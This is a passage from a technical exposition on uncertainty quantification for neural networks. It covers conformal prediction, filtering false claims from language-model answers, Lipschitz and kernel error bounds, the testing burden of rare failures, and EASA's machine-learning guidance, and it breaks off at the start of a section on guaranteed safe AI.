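1. List the possible thresholds in advance. For each one, set up the hypothesis that its true average loss exceeds α.
2. Calculate a p-value from the average calibration loss R̂. If R̂ is below α, a simple choice is exp(−2n(α − R̂)²), which limits the probability of seeing such a low average if the hypothesis were true.
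3. Reject hypotheses with a procedure that has a probability of at most δ of making even one false rejection. Any threshold whose hypothesis falls is safe to use.

For n = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.1, a single threshold passes if its average calibration loss is at most 0.066. If we divide δ equally among 1,000 thresholds, each must have a loss of at most 0.032. When the loss mostly falls as the threshold becomes more cautious, we can instead test the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious and stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ, so the limit stays at 0.066.

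A bound on the average loss still permits a few very large losses. In the thesis *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), Huang bounds measures that give more weight to large losses, such as the average loss in the worst tenth of cases. In a segmentation test that allowed a 20% chance of exceeding the limit, an earlier method that controls such a measure only on average exceeded it more than 20% of the time, while Huang's high-probability version stayed within the allowed rate. Huang also warns that conformal methods tend to produce uninformative sets when the underlying model is poor.

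### Jackknife methods

Split conformal prediction takes calibration examples away from training, which can noticeably reduce accuracy when there are only a few hundred patients. The *jackknife* uses every example for both training and calibration. For each example i, it trains a network on all the others and measures that network's error r_i on example i. The simplest version reports the prediction of a network trained on all the examples, plus or minus a high quantile of these errors. It has no coverage guarantee, because the errors come from the retrained networks, which may behave differently from the network that makes the prediction.

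The *jackknife+* fixes this by also using the retrained networks' predictions at the new input. If μ₋ᵢ(x) is the prediction of the network trained without example i, the interval runs from a low quantile of μ₋ᵢ(x) − r_i to a high quantile of μ₋ᵢ(x) + r_i. Alaa and van der Schaar cite the proven result that its coverage is at least 1 − 2α for any training method. With α = 0.05, the guarantee is 90% rather than 95%. A more conservative variant, the jackknife-minmax, guarantees 1 − α. Both need one training run per example, which is impractical for large networks.

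Alaa and van der Schaar's discriminative jackknife avoids the retraining. It estimates how the weights would change without example i using *influence functions*, which describe how the trained weights respond to a small change in the importance of one example. The estimate is a series, similar to a Taylor expansion, that gives the retrained weights exactly if the series is valid and has infinitely many terms. The proof of 1 − 2α coverage applies to this infinite series. In practice the method uses two terms and approximates the second. The theorem does not bound the error from omitting the rest, so the intervals that users compute have no proven coverage. The series also requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction around the trained weights, which is often not true for large networks.

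With a 90% target, the approximate intervals covered between 94% and nearly 100% of the outcomes in tests on four regression datasets. Dropout intervals covered at least 99.6%, and ensemble intervals between 0% and 24%. The ensemble figures are partly due to badly fitted networks. All methods used the same training settings, and on one dataset the ensemble's squared error was 12 times that of the discriminative jackknife. The discriminative jackknife's computation grows with both the number of examples and the number of weights, which Alaa and van der Schaar regard as its main limitation.

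These guarantees are also marginal. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) notes that training-conditional coverage can be proved for procedures other than the split method under assumptions of *algorithmic stability*, meaning that removing an example barely changes the predictions.

### Single inputs, groups and selected cases

No conformal method guarantees coverage at every individual input, because the impossibility theorems rule out useful intervals with that guarantee. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) stresses that users need to measure how close a method comes. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest two simple checks on further held-out data, comparing coverage between groups of inputs and between narrow and wide intervals. In the coin-toss example, the second check would show 90% coverage for the narrow intervals and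 100% for the wide ones.

For groups fixed in advance, calculating a separate q from each group's calibration examples solves the problem, because the rank proof then applies within every group. A 95% interval of finite length requires at least 19 calibration examples per group, and stable coverage requires many more. The groups can also be the true classes, as in Vovk's spam filter. Because the class of a new case is unknown, the method tests each possible label against that label's threshold and includes it in the set if it passes.

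Selection breaks the guarantee even when the new data come from the same source as the calibration data. If a company picks the alloy with the highest prediction out of 100, as in the earlier example, that alloy is not exchangeable with the calibration alloys.

One solution is to set the miss rate for each alloy to 0.05/100 = 0.0005. The probability that any of the 100 intervals misses is then at most 5%, so the selected alloy's interval also misses with probability at most 5%. This needs at least 1,999 calibration alloys from the same source as the candidates. Another solution is to calibrate on past selections. If the company has run 99 similar searches and measured the winner each time, the new winner is exchangeable with the old ones, and the ordinary procedure can use those 99 winners as calibration data. Exchangeability would fail if the company changed its search strategy in response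 to earlier results.

### Shifted data

The guarantee can still hold under a *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a model that predicts diseases from MRI scans. Its calibration set is 50% infants and 50% adults, but the patients it is used on are 5% infants and 95% adults. To correct for the shift, the method weights each calibration score by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how common that kind of input is in use divided by how common it is in the calibration data. Here an infant's score gets a weight of 0.1 and an adult's a weight of 1.9. The method then takes a weighted quantile of the scores, with the new input's weight assigned to an infinitely large score.

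With the correct ratio, the intervals again have coverage of at least 1 − α, but unequal weights reduce the effective sample size. This is usually measured as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which is about 550 for the 1,000 calibration scans in the example. An input that is much rarer in calibration than in use gets a large weight and may get an infinitely long interval. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 95% target, this happens once the input is roughly 53 times as common in use as in calibration.

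The conditions exclude many of the shifts that cause trouble in practice. For concrete older than any in the calibration data, the ratio is infinite, so no reweighting helps. For the pollution sensor, the relation between signals and gas changed, so weights based on the inputs alone would not restore coverage. The theorem also assumes that users know the ratio, but they normally have to estimate it.

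If the source drifts slowly, a user can give recent calibration cases more weight. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − 2 Σ w̃ᵢεᵢ

where w̃ᵢ is the normalised weight of case i. The term εᵢ is the total variation distance between the source of case i and that of the new case, meaning the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose we use only the latest 500 cases, and none has a distance above 0.01. A 95% target then guarantees at least 93%. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that nobody knows these distances exactly in advance, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why old data should count less than for certifying a figure.

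Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid assumptions about the shift by adjusting the nominal miss rate after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval at time t missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. Each miss lowers the nominal miss rate and widens later intervals, while each success narrows them slightly. If αₜ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss, so αₜ never drifts far outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the observed miss rate differs from α by at most about 1/(γT). With γ = 0.05, this bound is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 steps.

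This result holds for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses, but it limits only the average miss rate over time. A method that returned infinite intervals 95% of the time and empty ones otherwise would also satisfy it. The misses may also all fall in the week when the source changes. The update requires the true outcome soon after each prediction.

### Language models

A language model's answer may contain many claims and has no natural prediction interval. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead delete doubtful claims until the remaining ones are probably all true.

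The method splits each answer into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score. The score can be how often the claim reappears when the model answers the same question repeatedly, which resembles the agreement between dropout passes. People check the claims in a set of calibration answers. The conformal score of an answer is the highest confidence of any false claim in it, or zero if all its claims are true. With 99 calibration answers and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest of these scores. In a new answer, the method deletes every claim with a confidence of q or less. A false claim survives only if the answer's conformal score exceeds q, which has a probability of at most 10% by the rank proof.

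The method guarantees that at least 90% of the shortened answers contain no false claims, on average over questions like those in the calibration set. The guarantee does not apply to each topic separately or limit how much true information the method removes. If more than 10% of the calibration answers contain a false claim that the model repeats every time, q is the highest possible confidence and the method deletes everything. This still satisfies the guarantee, because an empty answer contains no false claims.

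Mohri and Hashimoto obtained guarantees of 80% to 90% on questions about facts and mathematics while keeping most of the original text. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) also requires each remaining step to follow from those before it, because a step in an argument is of little use if the method deletes the step before it. On mathematical problems, its method reached 90% correctness under this stricter definition and kept at least 80% of the claims.

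Huang's thesis applies a related idea to pairs of models and tests it on image classification and question answering. A small model answers when a conformal test indicates that its answer agrees with what a larger model would predict, and the larger model handles the rest. This keeps the larger model's level of reliability while using it for only a fraction of the inputs. The test checks for agreement with the larger model, not for correctness, so a wrong answer passes if both models would give it.

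## Guarantees from assumptions about the true function

Conformal prediction gives no guarantee for any particular input. To bound the error at every input, we have to make assumptions about the true function, and the simplest is a limit on how fast it can change.

### A limit on the rate of change

A function f is *Lipschitz continuous* with constant L if |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most L times the distance between x and x′, for every pair of inputs. Suppose an engineer measures a motor's temperature without noise and gets 40 °C at speed 10 and 52 °C at speed 20. The engineer also knows from physics that the temperature changes by at most 2 °C per unit of speed, so L = 2.

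At speed 14, the first measurement is 4 units away, so the temperature must be within 8 degrees of 40, between 32 and 48. The second is 6 units away, so the temperature must also be between 40 and 64. It is therefore between 40 and 48, which is certain if L is right. If each measurement may be off by up to 1 degree, the interval widens to between 39 and 49.

Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, give a similar bound for a network's prediction. If the network also has a Lipschitz constant of at most L and matches the nearest measurement, its error is at most

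2L · (distance to the nearest training input) + (largest possible noise)

The bound includes a factor of 2 because the true function and the network can differ from that measurement in opposite directions. For the motor without noise, the bound is 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 degrees. This is looser than the interval above because it uses only one measurement.

The bound grows steadily with distance from the data, while the spread of an ensemble may not. But the bound is useful only when a training input is close to the new input. With one input variable between 0 and 1, ten evenly spaced training inputs are enough to have one within 0.05 of any new value. With ten such variables, having a training input within 0.05 in every variable at once takes ten billion.

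*Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (Murali, Rojas and Baumann, 2026) assumes that class probabilities are Lipschitz. A classifier of this kind estimates a patient's risk of a complication by averaging the outcomes of similar patients. Suppose the true risk differs by at most 2 percentage points between patients within a certain distance of each other, and the data include 1,000 patients that close to the new one. If all 1,000 count equally, a standard bound puts the sampling error below 4.3 points with 95% probability, so the total error is below 6.3 points with at least that probability. Without the assumption, no number of patients would justify such a narrow interval, as in the example of the two imaginary hospitals.

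### Networks built for a distance bound

Ataei and colleagues obtain a more detailed bound by changing the network. In the first block, each input variable goes through its own small network, and the results are added. A layer of *splines*, curves made of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots, then turns these sums into a prediction. The knots come from training examples. After every training step, the method shrinks any weight matrix in the first block that could stretch distances by more than a set amount, which limits that block's Lipschitz constant.

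The bound at a new input has three parts:

- the measured errors at nearby knots
- the most that the function could bend between those knots
- the possible error of the first block, multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the spline block

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions about an unknown function. It requires a valid Lipschitz constant and a known bound on the noise. Its derivation also assumes that the true function is a chain of two blocks like the network's, and that all the error at the knots comes from the splines.

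In tests on six standard datasets, such as concrete strength and property values, the two-layer version's bounds missed 0.75% of the true values on one dataset and none on the other five. Ensembles of five networks, with intervals extending three times the spread on either side of the prediction, missed between 4% and 21%. If the errors were normally distributed with the spread as their standard deviation, these intervals would miss 0.3%.

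Ataei and colleagues point out that a very wide bound also has few misses. In another test, they hid a bump in the true function inside a gap in the data. Their bounds contained the function throughout the gap in all five versions of the test, but were on average 12 to 24 times as wide as those of a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process bounds also had no misses in four of the five versions.

They then used the bounds to control a simulated car that had to reach a goal without hitting other cars. A planner proposed a route, and a safety filter changed the controls as little as possible to avoid a collision, allowing for any error within the bounds. At the lowest level of acceleration noise, the car collided in 1.8% of runs with the group's earlier, all-spline method and 1.1% with the new one. This difference, eight collisions compared with five in 450 runs each, could easily be chance. The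 car reached its goal in 95.3% of runs with both methods, and got stuck slightly more often with the new one. Both methods use Lipschitz bounds, so the experiment does not show whether such bounds are safer than an ensemble's spread.

### A limit on complexity

The uniform bound by Teutsch and colleagues assumes a limit on the function's overall complexity instead of its rate of change. It uses a *kernel* k(x, x′), which measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is exp(−(x − x′)²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the inputs move apart. Its graph against x is a smooth bump centred on x′.

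Adding bumps with different heights and centres gives a space of functions. Each function in this space has a *norm*, which is larger for functions that vary more quickly. A single bump of height 1.2 has norm 1.2. A bump of height 3 and another of height −3 centred half a unit away mostly cancel, so their sum also stays between about −1.2 and 1.2, but its norm is 2.0 because it changes faster. The theorem assumes that the true function belongs to the space and that its norm is at most a known number B.

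The prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, μ(x) = Σ hᵢ(x)yᵢ. The weights hᵢ(x) depend on the kernel, the training inputs and a regularisation setting ρ, but not on the outcomes. Each outcome is yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + Mᵢ, where Mᵢ is noise, so the error splits into two parts:

f(x) − μ(x) = [f(x) − Σ hᵢ(x)f(xᵢ)] − Σ hᵢ(x)Mᵢ

The bracket is the error that would remain if the outcomes had no noise. For a function of norm 1, it can be at most σ̃(x), which we can compute from the kernel and the training inputs. For a function of norm B, it is at most B·σ̃(x). The full bound is therefore

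η(x) = B·σ̃(x) + noise term

The bound on the noise term depends on what we know about the noise. Suppose its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_M. Then, at one input x chosen in advance, the weighted noise is at most σ_M‖h(x)‖√(2 ln(2/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, where ‖h(x)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

The table shows the result for a single measurement, y = 2 at x = 0, with B = 3, σ_M = ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

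| Input x | Prediction | B·σ̃(x) | Noise term | Bound η(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 1.88 | 0.21 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |

At the measured input, almost all of the bound comes from noise. Far from that input, the measurement gives almost no information about the function, and the bound is B.

### From one input to all inputs

The failure probability δ appears only in the noise term, because the bound B·σ̃(x) holds with certainty if B is right. Dividing δ among Z grid points, as described earlier, replaces the factor √(2 ln(2/δ)) with √(2 ln(4Z/δ)) and adds a term for the gaps between the points.

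Because of the logarithm, the factor grows slowly as points are added or δ is lowered. With δ = 0.05, it is 2.7 for one input, 4.2 for 100 grid points and 6.0 for a million. Lowering δ to 0.001 with 100 points raises it from 4.2 to 5.1. A fine grid therefore makes the extra term for the gaps small without raising the factor much.

The factor is much larger if we know only the variance of the noise and nothing about its tails. It is then √(2Z/δ), which is 63 for 100 grid points and more than 6,000 for a million. Teutsch and colleagues acknowledge that this version quickly becomes impractical, and suggest either no longer requiring the guarantee to hold at all inputs or making further assumptions about the outcomes.

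The bound can also hold after every new measurement if each measurement gets a smaller share of δ than the last. However, the theorem treats the training inputs as fixed, so it does not cover a robot that chooses where to measure next based on earlier noisy outcomes. Once the bound has been computed from fixed training inputs, the robot can apply it at any input.

### A derived factor instead of 2

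A Gaussian process with the same kernel and a matching noise level makes the same prediction μ(x) as kernel regression and also gives a posterior standard deviation σ(x), so kernel regression has its own version of "mean ± 2 spreads". In the example above, σ(0.5) is 0.63, so two standard deviations are 1.26, while the proven bound is 2.09. If B were 6 instead of 3, the bound would be 3.97. The measurement, the prediction and σ(x) would be the same, so we can't tell from them which width is needed.

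In the bound, B multiplies σ̃(x), which is the worst-case error for a defined class of functions. The spread of an ensemble or of a set of dropout passes is not a worst-case error for any such class, so multiplying it by 2, or by any other fixed number, does not produce a bound of this kind.

Srinivas and colleagues published an influential bound for Gaussian processes in 2010. It multiplies σ(x) by a factor that depends on B and on the *maximum information gain*, the most that a given number of measurements could reveal about the function. Chowdhury and Gopalan improved the bound in 2017. Both versions use a single factor to account for noise and for ignorance about the function, which makes them wider than necessary.

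Fiedler and colleagues avoided this in one of their 2021 bounds by using ‖h(x)‖ for the noise, but the factor in that bound grows with the square root of the number of measurements, while the factor in Teutsch and colleagues' main result grows only logarithmically. In simulations by Teutsch and colleagues with up to 1,000 measurements, Fiedler's bound was up to 7.5% tighter than theirs when data were scarce and clearly wider when data were plentiful.

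The grid argument comes from *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019), which assumes that the true function is a random draw from a known Gaussian process and has a known Lipschitz constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error at every input is then at most √(2 ln(Z/δ))·σ(x) plus a small term for the gaps in the grid. For two input variables between 0 and 1, a grid spacing of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the paper's formulas give √(2 ln(Z/δ)) ≈ 4.9.

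This does not require B, but the probability is then averaged over the prior, as it is for a credible interval, so coverage for the actual function may be lower.

### Confidence intervals for very wide networks

*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2023) uses the neural tangent kernel to build confidence intervals for very wide networks. An ensemble of such networks measures only the variation in predictions caused by random starting weights, but a confidence interval must also account for variability in the data.

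They remove the random part with one extra network. It has the same starting weights as the main network, but its training labels are all zero, which is the average output of an untrained network. In the wide limit, its prediction after training is exactly the part of the main network's prediction that comes from the starting weights. Subtracting it from the main network's prediction gives the prediction of an infinitely large ensemble, while training only two networks.

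To measure how much the prediction varies with the data, the method splits the data into batches and computes a corrected prediction from each. Suppose five batches give predictions of 11.2, 11.9, 12.0, 12.3 and 12.6. The mean is 12.0 and the sample standard deviation is 0.52, so the 95% interval is 12.0 ± 2.78 × 0.52/√5, or 11.3 to 12.7. The factor 2.78 comes from the t-distribution, which allows for the small number of batches. With two batches, which require four networks, the factor rises to 12.7. An ordinary ensemble could give the same five predictions, but the calculation is valid here because the predictions differ as a result of each pair of networks being trained on different data.

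The theorem says that coverage approaches 95% as the dataset grows, at one input fixed in advance. It gives no figure for a finite dataset and does not cover all inputs at once. Its conditions include:

- networks wide enough to behave like kernel regression, with suitable scaling and random starting weights
- training to convergence on the whole dataset, in infinitely small steps
- a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values
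- independent examples from one source

The interval is also for the prediction the method would make with unlimited data. That prediction equals the true function only if the network can represent the function and the penalty does not distort the result.

Huang and colleagues ran simulations in which the true function was a sum of sine curves, with 100 datasets for each of 16 combinations of dataset size and number of input variables. The batch method's 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% for Monte Carlo dropout. The simulations tested a single point in the middle of the data and used hidden layers with 32 units per training example. At that ratio, a million examples would require 32 million units in each layer, so the results provide little evidence about networks of ordinary size.

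### Constants that nobody knows

The Lipschitz constant can sometimes be derived from physics, as for the motor. Lederer and colleagues note that simplified physical models often give one in control problems. No such model exists for how a tumour's volume depends on the voxels of a scan.

Estimating L from the data is unreliable. In noise-free data, the steepest slope between two points never exceeds the true L and is often smaller. The motor's temperature rises by 12 degrees over 10 units of speed, so the steepest slope in the data is 1.2, while the engineer's limit is 2. Murali and colleagues describe the usual remedy, multiplying the steepest slope by a chosen factor, and use a similar estimate in their experiments. A factor of 1.5 would give 1.8 for the motor, which is still below the engineer's limit.

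Similarly, a finite dataset can show that B is too small but not that it is large enough, because the function may vary more between the measurements. For example, if every function that passes through a set of noise-free measurements has a norm above 3, then B = 3 is too small.

Ataei and colleagues tested the effect of a Lipschitz constant that is too low, using a cosine curve with some noise.

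| Constant used, as a share of the full value | Average width of the bound | True values outside the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.98 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2.32 | 6.6% |
| 10% | 0.52 | 44.5% |

The prediction error was nearly the same in all three cases, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Counting misses on held-out data would have revealed it here, but only for inputs like those tested. The misses at the full value (1.5%) came from the noise, which was normally distributed and therefore unbounded, whereas the theorem assumes bounded noise.

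Choosing a kernel is also an assumption about the true function. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, point out that a smoother kernel covers a smaller class of functions. The function space of the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²) contains no function with a sharp corner. If a machine's response changes abruptly when a valve opens, no value of B makes the theorem apply.

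### Multipliers set by hand

Engineers often keep the form of a kernel bound but choose the factor themselves. Lederer and colleagues report that the constants in Srinivas's bound have prevented its rigorous use in control, and that people typically use heuristic values with no theoretical basis. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, say the same of a whole family of such bounds, but consider carefully chosen factors very useful in practice. They may be right, since a hand-set factor can work well on a particular machine. But the probability 1 − δ was proved for the derived factor, so if an engineer uses a smaller one, only testing can support the bound.

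Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, do something similar with an ensemble. They train five networks to predict how a machine responds to its controls, and assume that the error of the networks' average prediction is at most three times the spread of the predictions. They then compute the set of states from which a controller can avoid failure for any error within this limit. They prove that a machine starting in any of these states stays safe if the actual error is within the limit at every state, but the proof does not establish that this condition holds. The multiplier of 3 is a tunable setting, and raising it shrinks the set of states that the method declares safe.

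The method worked well in their experiments. In one, a simulated pendulum had to stay within 108 degrees of upright for 0.7 seconds. With 300 training examples, every state that the method declared safe was safe. A version that used only the average prediction, without the spread, declared some unsafe states safe. Wang and colleagues could check this because they knew the pendulum's equations. They had no exact equations for their wheeled robot, so they relied on a few test drives, in which it stayed inside the permitted area. They acknowledge that the spread may not accurately reflect the errors.

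They also tried limits from split conformal prediction with 95% marginal coverage, and found no safe states. Those limits had the same width everywhere, so the hardest states determined the width for all. Dividing each calibration error by the spread would have let the width vary. Even then, 95% marginal coverage would allow errors outside the limits at some states, and the safety proof requires every error to be within them.

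## What high-stakes decisions require and what a guarantee costs

Most decisions can tolerate some errors, though the pendulum's safety proof cannot. The acceptable number depends on how much harm an error would do and what resources it would take to prevent one.

### Use the measurement or pay for a review

Suppose an ensemble measures tumour volumes, and a hospital can either use each measurement directly or pay a radiologist $50 to repeat it. An error above 2 cm³ leads to the wrong treatment, which costs $100,000 on average. Smaller errors cost nothing, and we assume the radiologist catches every large one.

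If p is the probability of a large error, skipping the review costs $100,000 × p on average. The $50 review is cheaper if p is greater than 0.0005, or one in 2,000. In general, the break-even probability is c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the loss from an error.

For a scan with a spread of 0.5 cm³, a large error is one that exceeds four spreads, or 2 cm³. The table assumes that errors are normally distributed with mean zero.

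| Actual standard deviation of the error | Probability of an error above 2 cm³ | Expected cost without review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm³, equal to the spread | 0.006% | $6 | Skip the review |
| 0.575 cm³ | 0.05% | $50 | No difference |
| 0.685 cm³ | 0.35% | $350 | Review |
| 1.0 cm³ | 4.6% | $4,550 | Review |

The right choice changes once the spread is about 13% too small. Jain and Bates's measurements suggested that leaving out data variability alone makes an ensemble's spread 12% to 27% too small. Their figures come from classifiers, so the comparison is rough, but even an unbiased ensemble could plausibly lead to the wrong choice here. When the spread is 27% too small (the third row), the risk is 55 times what the spread implies.

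### A correct spread does not fix the tail

The decision can go wrong even if the spread equals the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 cm³ on 99% of scans and 4 cm³ on the other 1%, where scar tissue makes the networks less accurate. The overall standard deviation is still 0.5 cm³. But the probability of an error above 2 cm³ is 0.62%, about 100 times what it would be for a single normal distribution with the same standard deviation, and skipping the review costs $617 on average.

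A coverage test would not reveal this. The interval "mean ± 2 spreads" contains the true volume in 99.1% of these scans, so it looks too wide for a 95% target. A developer who narrowed it would make the program seem even safer.

Chebyshev's inequality gives the strongest guarantee possible from a standard deviation alone. For errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the probability of an error of at least kσ is at most 1/k². To limit the risk to p, we need k = 1/√p. If the distribution has a single peak, the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality reduces k by a third. The table gives k under each assumption.

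| Permitted risk | Normal errors | Any distribution with a single peak | Any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 | 67 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 4.9 | 667 | 1,000 |

At a 5% failure rate, the interval is roughly twice as wide if we know only the variance of the errors as it is if we assume they are normal. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a standard deviation of 0.5 cm³ gives ± 1.9 cm³ for normal errors and ± 50 cm³ if we know only the variance. The wider interval is useless for a 12 cm³ tumour, but no shorter one is safe in general. For example, an error that is zero in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and 50 cm³ in the remaining case has the same variance.

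Any statement about rare errors based on the spread of predictions therefore depends mostly on assuming that errors are normally distributed. A few hundred test cases can show whether a normal distribution fits the middle of the error distribution, but they contain almost no information about errors that occur once in 10,000 cases.

### How many trials a rare failure takes

As with calibration sets, the calculation uses (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that a program with failure probability p completes n independent trials without a failure. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, this probability must be at most 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, about 3/p trials without a failure are needed. That is 5,990 trials for the hospital's limit of one in 2,000, about 30,000 for one in 10,000 and about three million for one in a million.

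These numbers assume that no failure occurs. If one does, the required number of trials rises to about 4.7/p. Even a program whose true failure rate is a third of the limit has only a 37% chance of completing 3/p trials without a failure.

If checking a test case costs c, the same as a review, the 3/p cases that the hospital needs cost 3c/p in total. Since p is c/L, this total is 3L. Showing that the program is good enough to run without review costs about three times the loss from a single large error, or $300,000 here. The hospital recovers this amount after about 6,000 unreviewed scans, as long as scans keep coming from the same source.

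The test cases must also resemble the scans that the hospital would leave unreviewed. Suppose a conformal interval misses the true volume in at most one of 2,000 scans overall, and the hospital skips the review whenever the interval extends no more than 2 cm³ on either side of the prediction. If only a tenth of scans qualify and all the misses fall among them, the miss rate in that group could be one in 200. The hospital should fix its rule in advance and count large errors among the held-out scans that satisfy it.

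A Bayesian calculation is no more encouraging. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, as in the coin example, the probability that n trials without a failure will be followed by n more is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is only slightly more than one half. A million successful cases are therefore weak evidence that the next million will all succeed, unless we have other reasons to think the program is reliable.

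### Lessons from life-critical software

Engineers faced this problem long before neural networks were common in safety-critical work. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as flight controls, where the permitted probability of failure is one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a system runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails, so testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, on average, to produce a single failure.

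Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. A network that reads scans resembles such a program, because it can process years of scans in a short time. But someone must also determine whether each answer is correct, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes much longer than running the program. At $50 a scan, checking three million scans would cost $150 million. For a network that imitates a physical simulation, the simulation supplies the correct answers, so large tests are more realistic.

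Fixing each failure and extrapolating the improvement can still require an impractical amount of testing. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if this trend continued perfectly, a flight control system would need 23 fixes, and finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. Retraining a neural network on a failure can also change its answers on any input, so earlier successes no longer count as tests of the new version.

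The argument that redundancy gets around these numbers depends on failures being independent. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 cases, independent failures would coincide only once in a million. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, even for programs that separate teams wrote. If a tenth of one program's failures also affect the other, the two fail together once in 10,000 cases, 100 times as often. The case for independence is weaker still for a deep ensemble, because its networks share training data and architecture.

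Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability one can scientifically justify are relatively modest. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

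### What the European aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, asks applicants for a guarantee much like training-conditional coverage. Its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, includes the objective that applicants provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". If G is the gap between a model's error in development and its expected error in operation, the bound has the form

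P[G < ε] > 1 − δ

where the probability refers to the draw of the training data. The concept paper gives a classical example for N training examples and a family of models with VC dimension d:

G < √((d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

With a VC dimension of one million and a million examples, the right-hand side is 0.83. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is almost uninformative. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 124 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the training set is unreasonably large, and suggests using bounds from test data in the meantime. By a standard inequality, about 15,000 independent test cases give a margin of 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the network's size.

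These bounds concern the average over all inputs, and EASA tells applicants to account for this when they convert an error rate into a probability of failure. It also asks them to look for regions of the input space where errors are concentrated. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating machine learning probabilities to aviation safety analysis is difficult and needs further study.

To handle inputs unlike the training data, EASA requires applicants to define the conditions in which the model will operate, detect inputs outside them, and have another function take over when this happens. EASA admits that this monitoring may be much more complicated for cameras and other sources with many input variables. A monitor could use an ensemble's spread as one signal, but, as with the pollution sensor, the relation between inputs and outcomes can change while the inputs still look familiar.

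EASA also limits how much can depend on a model. Each aviation component has an assurance level based on how severe its failure would be, and according to the 2024 paper, EASA will initially accept no machine-learning components at the two highest levels, A and B. A draft industry standard from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) similarly goes no higher than level C for airborne systems, and it covers only models that do not continue learning in service.

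EASA is still developing the rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's article *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that this proposal keeps an initial limit on criticality and forbids learning during operation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments closing in August, that extends it to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no person present.

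In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants, including whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, how they verified generalisation, and how they will detect data drift after deployment. An applicant cannot answer any of these questions with a reported spread alone.

Demanding more evidence also causes harm if it delays a system that would prevent accidents. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposed third issue, describes an attempt to account for this. If an applicant can show that an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the required assurance level by one step, except for the most catastrophic types of failure.

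### Proofs about a model of the world

Some researchers want advanced AI systems to meet a stricter standard than testing can. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose systems with three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
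- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not

In the pendulum experiment, the world model is the predicted motion with its assumed error limit, the specification is the permitted range of angles, and the verifier is the calculation of the safe states.

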